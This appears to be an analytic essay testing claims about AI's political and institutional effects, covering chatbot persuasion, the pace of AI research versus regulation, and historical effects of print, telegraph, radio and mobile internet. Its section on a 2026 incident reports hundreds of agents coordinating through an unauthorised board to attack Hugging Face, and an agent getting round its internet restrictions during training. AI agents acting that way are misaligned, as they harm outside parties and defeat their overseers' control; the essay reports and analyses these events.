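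### From survey answers to elections

An effect on survey answers does not by itself show an effect on history. For the 12.9-point effect found in an experiment to change history, voters would have to hold such conversations outside a paid study, and the effect would have to last until election day and change votes as well as ratings. The other side's campaign would have to fail to cancel it out, the election would have to be close, and the winner would have to govern differently from the way the loser would have.

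Limited exposure alone would remove most of the effect in a real electorate. Participants in the 2026 study were paid to talk and did so for a median of 14 minutes, while a voter can delete a campaign's message in a second. The table applies the study's immediate and later effects to electorates in which different shares of people have one such conversation.

| Share of voters who talk with the AI | Average shift right away | Average shift months later |
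|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.13 points | 0.02 points |
| 10 percent | 1.3 points | 0.19 points |
| Everyone | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |

These points measure agreement with a policy, and people may change their view of a policy without changing their vote. If a rival campaign with an equally good model reaches half as many voters, it halves every figure again. Experience with advertising supports this caution. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 experiments by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, which found that political advertisements have small effects whatever the message and whoever sees it. They also accept that in mass persuasion the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

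Those who worry about AI reply that older campaigns could neither tailor a message to each voter nor talk to millions of people at once. The experiments give little support to the point about tailoring. The point about scale is stronger, because a party could never hire enough canvassers for a 14-minute conversation with every voter. A model could conduct all of those conversations, though the party would still have to persuade voters to take part.

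That obstacle is smaller for the companies that run chatbots, because they don't have to interrupt people with unwanted messages. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with a chatbot every week, sometimes about politics. If a company made its model argue for some positions and refuse to argue for others, rival parties could not cancel the effect by using the same model. A small bias could then reach a large part of the electorate repeatedly. It is an open question whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and answering it matters more than another comparison with champion debaters.

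Persuasive AI might also help the public. A small charity could make its case as skilfully as a large company. Voters who hear more factual claims may end up better informed, but only if those claims are true, since participants in the 2026 study could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

### What people could undo

Voters can correct a bad choice at the next election if that election is fair and the winner has not done something irreversible, such as starting a nuclear war. Persuasion that fades within months leaves them free to do so. If they elect a party because of false claims about the reservoir, they can discover the truth, vote for another party and perhaps drain the reservoir.

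Losing the ability to find out what the public thinks would be harder to recover from. If fake accounts filled social media, invented citizens flooded consultations and AI agents answered surveys, a government could believe that an unpopular policy had wide support. Opponents of the policy might believe it too and keep quiet, even though they were the majority, and their silence would make the error harder to notice and correct.

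Older methods of measuring public opinion would still work, however. If interviewers visit 1,000 people picked at random from the electoral register, and everyone answers honestly, the result will be within about three percentage points of the truth 19 times out of 20. A million fake accounts can't change that, because they have no home for an interviewer to visit. A secret ballot also counts people, however many messages are posted online. In practice many people refuse to be interviewed, and visits cost far more than an online survey, but governments and newspapers could pay for them if they had to.

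A survey of real people is less helpful if they have taken their opinions from the same few chatbots. It would measure their views accurately, but a majority might hold its view because of a company's choice of training data. This influence could last much longer than a single campaign's, since people would keep talking to the chatbots. They could still recover from it as long as they were free to publish other views, build other models and ask their neighbours. To make the influence permanent, a government would have to take away those freedoms, which would require police and soldiers, or machines that could replace them.

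## Test the claim on the pace of decisions

Voters may have to wait five years to correct a mistake at an election, which is soon enough if the mistake does little harm in the meantime. According to premise 4, however, consequential choices now arrive faster than institutions can make them and correct their mistakes.

The premise compares how fast new technologies appear with how fast institutions can make decisions about them. Suppose a regulator can examine two new technologies a year. If two appear each year, it keeps up. If three appear each year, it is ten behind after a decade, and if twenty appear, it is eighteen behind after one year. AI could speed up the regulator's work as well as the arrival of new technologies, so fast progress in AI does not prove that a backlog will grow.

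### From 25-fold growth to a century in a decade

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed case for premise 4 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They start from two trends. The computing hardware for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. A million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and by early 2025 a million tokens from a better model cost about four cents. Together, the trends would let companies multiply the number of copies of a model they run by 2.5 × 10 = 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.

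Such growth makes little difference to total research effort until AI does a substantial share of the research. If AI contributed a thousandth as much as human researchers, it would match them in just over two years. Total research effort would then grow 13-fold over the following year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human researchers within two decades and could do so much sooner.

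Research effort has diminishing returns because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and because people working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total effort would have to grow about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century's worth of technological progress. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for ten years after matching human research effort. That is about ten-million-fold growth, far more than the estimate requires.

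To show what this would do to decisions, they imagine history after 1925 at ten times its actual speed. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Manhattan Project drops its first bomb three months after starting. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis shrink to about 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing the nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

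If technology advanced ten times faster and people also thought and talked ten times faster, nothing would change except the dates. The danger comes from speeding up technology alone, which is like keeping its actual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. According to a footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' notice.

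The Cuban example shows how a lack of time can spoil a decision. It is weaker evidence that faster research would shorten a crisis, because the length of this one depended on how fast ships crossed the Atlantic and how long leaders took to answer each other. A legislature that finds a 15-day notice period too long can also shorten it.

### Experiments take time however fast anyone thinks

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that AI's thinking can largely make up for slow experiments and slow adoption. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, three for thinking and seven for trials. If AI did all the thinking instantly, development would still take seven years, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. A tenfold gain would require thinking to take up nine of the original ten years.

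MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise the problem and allow for it by supposing that a century's progress in a decade might require ten times more growth in AI effort than their simple model suggests. They still expect AI to exceed this. But extra thinking won't speed up the drug unless it changes the trials. They therefore add that AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest much better, and that investors would pay for more laboratories and robots. They point out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine made no progress.

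The reply about better experiments is the strongest of these. If nine drugs in ten fail their trials and AI could identify the failures beforehand, the same clinics could test ten times as many good drugs. Each drug would still take seven years to test, so regulators would face many more decisions but have years of warning about each one. The reply about averages is weaker. A century of progress in mathematics within a decade would give governments few urgent choices, and most new weapons need laboratories and factories. Software is the main exception, because someone can use a new method of breaking into computers on the day AI discovers it.

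### Why adoption may set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus on adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they argue that AI has its effects when people turn better models into useful applications, and that people, organisations and institutions limit how fast this happens. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: researchers develop a model, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are widely known.

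Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they do not mean trivial. They accept that new models now reach hundreds of millions of people at once, but they distinguish this access from use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, about 12 percent said in 2024 that they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier.

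Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect AI that improves itself to remove these limits, because a better design can't make a hospital change its procedures. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains their further claim that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely adopted the last one. That seems right for medicine, where developers have to learn from practice, but doubtful for AI research, because AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that today's judgements about what it can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if this happens.

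In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their argument about slow adoption to jobs. They explain that the risk of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker does not need to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend strengthening the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, but doubt that the US government, with its many vetoes and procedures, is good at organising such work.

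Slow adoption therefore both weakens and supports premise 4. It gives institutions time by delaying most of the changes they would have to deal with. But a hospital that takes five years to adopt a new scheduling system may take as long to adopt better security, and criminals can act in the meantime.

### Figures for adoption and research in 2026

The available figures show slow adoption. In the talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan estimates that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. More recently, the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). If it keeps growing at that rate,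 six points a year, half of all firms will use AI in a little under five years. This share does not measure how much any firm has changed.

AI is advancing much faster inside the companies that develop it. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that the best score on PostTrainBench, a test of whether AI agents can improve a freely available language model, rose from 9.9 percent in September 2025 to 23.2 percent in March 2026. By August it had reached 44.7 percent, though the model that achieved this used specially designed software and scored 34.1 percent without it. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to ratings made by its own models.

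Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. One would expect this if the remaining work still takes as long as before. Even if Claude did its 26 percent instantly, the other 74 percent would limit the pace to 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times the old speed. The pace would double only if AI halved the time the whole process takes.

Individual tasks have sped up more than work as a whole. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* showing that Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported about fourfold gains with its Claude Mythos Preview model. People's estimates of their own productivity are hard to interpret, but they are rising.

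### Can AI research speed itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or computing hardware. Their condition is

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

where each factor is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

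They calculate that the condition holds if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points roughly doubles researchers' productivity. If algorithms improve in the same proportion, their efficiency doubles again, and the loop continues. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently raised productivity by only about 9 percent. A first doubling would then lead to further efficiency gains of about 47, 24 and 13 percent, and the acceleration would fade.

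The estimate is rough because it relies on what engineers say about how much AI helps them, and the effect has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call their figures "very loose". They list several things that could stop an acceleration, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

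MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends heavily on a weak step, the assumption that more thinking can replace experiments. Experiments are a large part of AI research too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of models. Two of them had earlier tried to measure how far researchers' labour could replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Companies also publish almost nothing about how much computing power they give to AI systems that do research. The assumption is therefore untested even in AI research, where data ought to be easiest to collect.

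Forecasts of AI progress differ. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that better software alone could sustain an acceleration. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects progress to be closer to linear, because adding more AI agents to a problem leads to more wasted and repeated work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that progress can't shoot up towards infinity unless the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, endless rounds fit into a year, whereas only two fit if every round takes six months.

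Even a strong acceleration might lend little support to premise 4 if it stayed inside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making an algorithm more efficient, from broad ones that affect the rest of the economy. When a laboratory trains its models more cheaply, a government has nothing new to decide unless the models also become able to do something new outside AI research.

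### Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 allows a more direct comparison of how fast AI systems and the people responsible for them act. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computers when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models for others to download. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, Fortune and Axios.

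| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| The attack begins | 11 July | 0 |
| It ends | 13 July | 2 |
| Hugging Face discloses it | 16 July | 5 |
| OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 9 |
| OpenAI announces that it has paused part of its training for two weeks | 18 August | 38 |
| OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 26 August | 46 |

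Nine days is quick for a company investigating itself, but the attack was over within three. Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had also been training models for months while they had access to a shared message board, and noticed only after the attack. The company clearly didn't correct the error in time, but it is less clear that it lacked the capacity to notice it. If the messages and files averaged 200 words, a person would need about 980 hours to read them all, while a model at $2 per million tokens could read them for about $37. AI caused the problem, but it could also have helped detect it if someone had known where to look.

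Public authorities moved more slowly. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events and that the European duty to report them also has important limits. Similar incidents could therefore go unreported, and regulators can't correct errors they don't know about. But the attack did not cause the kind of permanent harm that a precipice requires, and OpenAI was able to change its training afterwards.

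### Companies pause while governments hold back

By then many people inside the industry wanted to be able to slow down. According to a copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 1,134 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement on the subject by 28 July, 267 of them anonymously. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards.

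On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first measure alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. The other two measures need agreement from competitors and governments.

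Several companies did pause some of their work. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

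These pauses show that a company can respond within days once it knows about a problem and wants to stop, but not that companies will keep doing so when a competitor carries on. The companies also decide when to resume.

Governments have mostly chosen not to impose a slower pace. On 25 September the United States announced a channel through which it and China could discuss AI incidents. Four days later President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The European Union had already postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review explained in July.

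Such decisions are weak evidence that governments *cannot* keep up. A parliament that postpones a rule by more than a year has had time to think about it. Its reasons may be bad, but more time or better information would not necessarily change them, just as a perfect summary would not settle the debate on assisted dying.

### What anyone has measured

The growth in computing hardware and the fall in the cost of running models have been measured, although the sources for both include rough estimates. The 25-fold growth in AI research effort is only inferred from these measurements, because a model that scores as well as its predecessor at a tenth of the price doesn't necessarily do ten times as much useful research. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade requires AI to match human researchers and to overcome the delays of experiments, and neither has happened.

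The Hugging Face incident provides measurements of institutional delays, but they come from one company's mistakes over a few months. They support a limited version of premise 4: AI agents can already act faster than their supervisors notice. It is a much larger step to infer that consequential choices in general now arrive faster than institutions can correct them.

Measuring that gap would require a record of AI-related decisions over several years, showing when each problem arose, when the responsible institution learned of it, when it acted and when the action worked. If the intervals between these dates grew along with the number of unresolved problems, the regulator's backlog would be real. If problems multiplied but institutions resolved them just as quickly, AI would have made their work harder but still manageable. Nobody has published such a record, so the general claim that choices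 outpace correction remains an inference about the present and a forecast about the future.

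## Compare what was predicted for earlier information technologies with what they did

Forecasts about information technology go back at least to Plato, and many are old enough to check. We can compare what people at the time predicted for writing, print, the telegraph, radio and the internet with an effect of each that researchers have since measured. We can also ask how long the effect took to appear and whether anyone could undo it.

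*AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) distinguishes between structural and contingent consequences of a technology, which helps to explain why so many of these forecasts failed. Structural consequences follow from how the technology works. For example, a press prints thousands of identical copies without the errors that scribes make. Contingent consequences depend on what people and institutions do with the copies. The famous predictions usually jump from a structural consequence, such as faster messages, to a contingent one, such as peace.

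### Writing kept accounts long before it told stories

In the *Phaedrus*, which Plato wrote in about 370 BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who rely on written marks will stop using their memories and will only seem wise, because they will have read a great deal that nobody has taught them.

Writing was more than 2,800 years old when Plato made this complaint, which modern writers like to quote as the first warning about a new information technology. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) dates the invention of writing to about 3200 BC. The earliest texts come from Uruk, in what is now southern Iraq. Of roughly 5,000 tablets and fragments, about 85 percent are administrative records of things like barley, beer, sheep and labour. Most of the rest are word lists, which apprentice scribes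 copied to learn the signs. The first literary texts appeared some 600 years later.

Thamus was therefore right that people would rely on marks instead of memory, but he was thinking of students. The first large effect was on institutions, which could now keep track of more goods and workers than any official could remember. It is hard to measure how much this changed their decisions, because no set of similar cities exists in which half had writing and half did not. The Seshat comparison of past societies could not show whether writing made states grow or growing states adopted writing.

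Writing was also surprisingly easy to lose. The palaces of Mycenaean Greece used a script called Linear B almost entirely for accounts. When the palaces fell, around 1200 BC, nobody needed the accounts, and the Greeks, including Plato's ancestors, forgot how to write. No Greek writing survives from about the next four centuries.

### Print and the growth of cities

Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the whole world, and that no empire or religious sect had had more influence on human affairs. He was writing 170 years after Gutenberg, so he was assessing printing's effects more than predicting them. His assessment was also hard to confirm. By 1500 the price of books had fallen by two thirds and printers had set up presses in 205 European cities, but economists who studied national productivity and income found no evidence of an effect.

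Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked at the populations of individual cities instead, because people moved to places that offered better wages. Cities with an early press grew by about 31 percent between 1500 and 1600, and other cities by 7 percent. This comparison is unfair because printers favored big cities. The 30 percent of cities with a press had 58 percent of the urban population. After Dittmar adjusts for size, ports, universities, local institutions and other factors, the extra growth is about 21 percent. The same cities had no clear growth advantage between 1400 and 1500, before print could have had much effect.

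Printers might still have picked cities that were likely to grow anyway, for reasons the data don't capture. Dittmar therefore uses an instrumental variable, something that affected a city's chance of getting a press but had no other effect on its growth. He proposes distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. For decades, only Gutenberg's associates and the people they trained knew how to cast metal type, so printing spread to nearby cities first.

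In Dittmar's figures, doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowers its chance of having a press by about 4.2 percentage points and its growth over the next century by about 2.1 percent. If distance affected growth only through presses, we can use these figures to estimate a press's effect on growth. Going from no chance of a press to certainty takes about 24 steps of 4.2 points, and 2.1 percent compounded 24 times is about 65 percent. With unrounded figures, Dittmar gets 78 percent. The estimate is very imprecise, since his data would fit any effect from 1 percent to about 215 percent.

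The assumption about distance is also open to doubt. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, points out that more than 120 cities had presses by 1480, so printing was available locally almost everywhere well before 1500. She also simulated an outcome that depended only on distance from one randomly chosen place, then tested whether distance from a different random place seemed to matter. It did in 94 percent of the trials, although a sound test should give a false positive in only about 5 percent. Places near each other tend to be alike, so distance from almost anywhere can look important.

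Dittmar had partly anticipated this. He repeated his analysis with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no detectable effect of printing with any of them. Five cities are a small test, however, and the 21 percent figure is safer to rely on because it doesn't use distance from Mainz.

In a smaller sample with population figures for every century, nearly all the benefit of print went to 16 ports. By 1600 they were about four times as large as would be expected from ports without a press. In inland cities the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Dittmar attributes this to the hundreds of manuals that presses produced on arithmetic, bookkeeping and exchange rates, skills that were most profitable where merchants could ship goods cheaply by water. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp. Carrying 21 from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost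 as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days, so cities without a press got much less of the benefit.

In Germany and the Netherlands, cities with presses did no better than their neighbours over the long run, and often did worse. Dittmar suggests that religious war may have cancelled the gains there. Print had helped spread the religious ideas people were fighting over.

### Protestants, and witches

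In the 1570 edition of his *Actes and Monuments*, the Protestant writer John Foxe predicted that the pope would have to abolish printing or "printing at length will root him out". The papacy survived without abolishing printing. The Catholic Church lost about half of Germany and most of northern Europe, but it printed catechisms and polemics of its own.

Foxe was right that presses favoured the Reformation. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014) also used distance from Mainz and found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. A 2012 draft of the paper put the figure at 52.1 points. The difference shows how much such an estimate depends on the analyst's choices, and Zhao's objection applies to both versions. *A time to print, a time to reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini) found that towns with a mechanical clock were 34 to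 40 points more likely to have a press, and again that the press influenced the adoption of Protestantism. This check is useful but not independent, because Rubin worked on both papers.

How quickly printing had an effect depends on the starting point. The first officially Protestant territories appeared about 75 years after Gutenberg's press, but Martin Luther's writings spread within weeks once he had something to print. By the end of 1517, two months after his Ninety-Five Theses, printers had issued his work in five cities from Wittenberg to Basel. Zhao traced pamphlets by Luther that were printed in several cities and found that they appeared more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg only about a month later, on average, than they did closer to it.

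The effects of printing also depended heavily on who controlled the presses. *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), the researchers' own summary on Naked Capitalism, reports that cities with more competing printing firms later produced more Protestant books and pamphlets, even allowing for how much they had printed before. A single printer with a privilege to protect had reason to avoid work that might endanger it. Qadri and colleagues attribute the split in the Church to the press together with translations into everyday languages and princes who protected the reformers.

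The same presses spread instructions for finding witches. In 1487 the Dominican friar Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, which described witches as members of a satanic conspiracy and explained to judges how to interrogate and convict them. People had believed in witches for centuries, but hunting them on a large scale was new. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Educated readers took the theory seriously, and the trials spread while literacy and humanist education grew.

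To test whether the *Malleus* made a difference, sociologists followed 553 central European cities from the fifteenth to the seventeenth century. For each year, they counted the editions printed in the previous ten years and gave more weight to those printed nearby, so an edition from 100 kilometres away counted twice as much as one from 400 kilometres away. Most of the cities never held a witch trial, but those with more exposure to the book were more likely to hold a first one, as were those whose neighbours had recently held trials.

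This is weaker evidence of causation than the work on city growth, because printers may have issued the *Malleus* where magistrates already wanted to read it. In *Witch Trials*, which covers more than 43,000 defendants in 21 countries, the economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ instead attribute the trials to Catholic and Protestant churches competing for followers by showing who could better protect people from the devil. Both explanations may be true, in which case print contributed by helping to create the rival churches and by giving their judges a manual.

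The worst witch-hunting did not come until roughly 1560 to 1630, about a century after Kramer's book. Courts then stopped trying people for witchcraft during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, while printing continued to expand.

### The telegraph, cotton and war

In August 1858 engineers completed the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. That year Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote in *The Story of the Telegraph*, "It is impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist". The cable failed within weeks, and the American Civil War began three years later.

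A lasting transatlantic telegraph connection opened on 28 July 1866, and its effect on trade is among the best measured in the history of information technology. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, collected daily cotton prices from New York and Liverpool newspapers for a year before and a year after. Cotton made up more than half of American exports. Before the cable, news of Liverpool prices took 7 to 15 days to reach New York by steamship. If the news and the cotton each took ten days to cross, a merchant had to guess what cotton would fetch twenty days after the latest price he knew. With the cable delivering the news in a day, he had to look only eleven days ahead.

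The average price gap between the two cities fell by 35 percent, according to Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein's (2021) review of Steinwender's findings. Exports rose on average. They also became more volatile, because merchants could now send more cotton when Liverpool was short of it and less when it wasn't. Steinwender estimates that the gain was worth 8 percent of the annual value of American cotton exports, and that about three quarters of it came from sending cotton at better times.

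Other things changed after the Civil War, so comparing prices in two years is not enough to show that the cable was responsible. Before 1866, storms delayed some ships and not others, and prices in the two cities were closer together when the news had crossed quickly. After 1866, the price gap widened again when the cable broke down. Storms and cable breakdowns have little to do with the demand for cotton, so these price changes are more likely to reflect the speed of news.

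The telegraph's benefit depended on transport as well as news. Andrabi and colleagues note that earlier research on the telegraph mostly concerned countries linked by efficient shipping across the sea. In India before the railways, a merchant could learn that grain was expensive in another district and still have no affordable way to send grain there.

Briggs and Maverick correctly predicted that the telegraph would let nations exchange thoughts quickly, but they misjudged what those thoughts would be. On 13 July 1870 Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chancellor, received a telegram from the spa town of Ems about a conversation between his king and the French ambassador. Bismarck shortened it so that each side seemed to have insulted the other, and gave it to the press. France declared war six days later. The quarrel had deeper causes, and Bismarck could have published his version without a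 telegraph. But slower news would have given both governments more time to find out what the two men had actually said.

### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer, told an American magazine in October 1912 that wireless "will make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". The First World War began 22 months later, and its armies and navies used wireless throughout.

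Broadcasting to the public came after that war, and Germany provides an unusually clear test of its political effects because control of the stations changed hands abruptly. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues compared places with strong and weak radio signals. This avoids comparing radio owners with other people, who might differ from them in many other ways. Signal strength in a town depends partly on the location of the transmitter and the hills in between, which the town's voters did not choose.

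From 1929 the Weimar government broadcast pro-government political news, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could hear it. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. By the election of 5 March, radio was helping the Nazis. It later brought the party new members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. However, in places with little history of antisemitism, antisemitic broadcasts had the opposite effect.

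Radio both helped and hurt the Nazis, but it did not decide the outcome on its own. Their share of the vote rose from 18 percent in 1930 to 37 percent in July 1932, even though the government broadcast against them.

In Rwanda, a private radio station, RTLM, went on air in July 1993 and urged its listeners to attack the Tutsi minority. In about a hundred days from April 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary citizens killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott used a method much like that of Adena and colleagues in Germany, comparing the number of people later prosecuted in nearby villages where hills caused radio reception to differ. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, roughly 10 percent of the total. Much of the effect on militia violence came through neighbouring villages, as people who had heard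 the broadcasts drew in others who had not.

Researchers disagree about this result. The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier interviewed convicted perpetrators, most of whom spoke of pressure from neighbours, local leaders and armed groups, and seldom gave radio as their reason. Gordon Danning argued in 2018 that a map of where people could receive a station is a poor guide to who listened. Interviews can't settle the matter either, because perpetrators may not know what influenced them, or may prefer to say that they had no choice. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right, nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without the station, though ten percent of the participation in a genocide is still an enormous effect.

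### Microchips and mobile internet

In June 1989, days after Chinese troops cleared Tiananmen Square, former US president Ronald Reagan told an audience in London that "the Goliath of totalitarianism will be brought down by the David of the microchip." The Berlin Wall opened five months later, but most East Germans didn't have a telephone at home, so microchips can't have had much to do with it. The Chinese government survived and later became a major buyer of facial-recognition systems.

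Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied how the internet affects governments in general by following the spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for ordinary browsing. Their *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021) uses surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared how opinion changed in regions that gained coverage and in regions of the same country that did not yet have it. Companies might have built networks first in regions that were changing for other reasons, so the researchers also used lightning, which damages equipment and slows construction.

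On average, people approved less of their government once they had mobile internet, partly because they learned about real corruption. After the Panama Papers, for instance, people in regions with 3G came to see their governments as more corrupt. This fits Reagan's prediction, but the effect was absent where the government censored the internet, which is where he most expected it. In Europe, mobile internet reduced the vote for elected governments, and populist parties gained from this while other opposition parties didn't.

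Some consequences were less dramatic and plainly good. The Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks, compares online shopping with the transatlantic cable and cites evidence that online shopping made life insurance cheaper. Steinwender's result for cotton is similar, since in both cases people could find a better price sooner.

John Perry Barlow, an early campaigner for freedom online, made a much larger claim in *Harper's Magazine* in 1995. He had thought the internet was the biggest thing since Gutenberg, but now called it the "most transforming technological event since the capture of fire". No study can test this yet, because only about thirty years have passed. Thirty years after Gutenberg's press, in 1480, printers were at work in more than 120 cities, but Luther had not been born and the faster growth that Dittmar measured had not yet happened.

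### Claims and effects side by side

| Technology | Claim at the time | Measured effect | Delay | Did people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | It will weaken memory (Plato, about 370 BC) | About 85 percent of the earliest tablets are administrative | Some 600 years from accounts to literature | Greece lost writing for about four centuries |
| Print: cities | It has changed the whole world (Bacon, 1620) | About 21 percent extra growth from 1500 to 1600 | 50 to 150 years | In part, through war in Germany and the Netherlands |
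| Print: religion | It will root out the pope (Foxe, 1570) | Cities with a press at least 29 points more likely to be Protestant | About 75 years | In some places, by force or migration |
| Print: witch-hunting | None recorded here | First trials more likely near new editions of the *Malleus* | About a century to the peak | Courts stopped, after some 45,000 executions |
| Telegraph | Old hostilities cannot continue (Briggs and Maverick, 1858) | Cotton price gap down 35 percent | Under a year | The gap widened whenever the cable failed |
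| Radio: Germany | War will be impossible (Marconi, 1912) | Slowed the Nazis' growth, then helped them | Five weeks to change direction | The regime fell in 1945, after a world war |
| Radio: Rwanda | As above | About 51,000 perpetrators, a disputed estimate | Nine months | The regime fell in July 1994, but the dead were dead |
| Mobile internet | The microchip will defeat totalitarianism (Reagan, 1989) | Lower approval of governments that don't censor it | Within a few years of coverage | Voters and censors can both change it |

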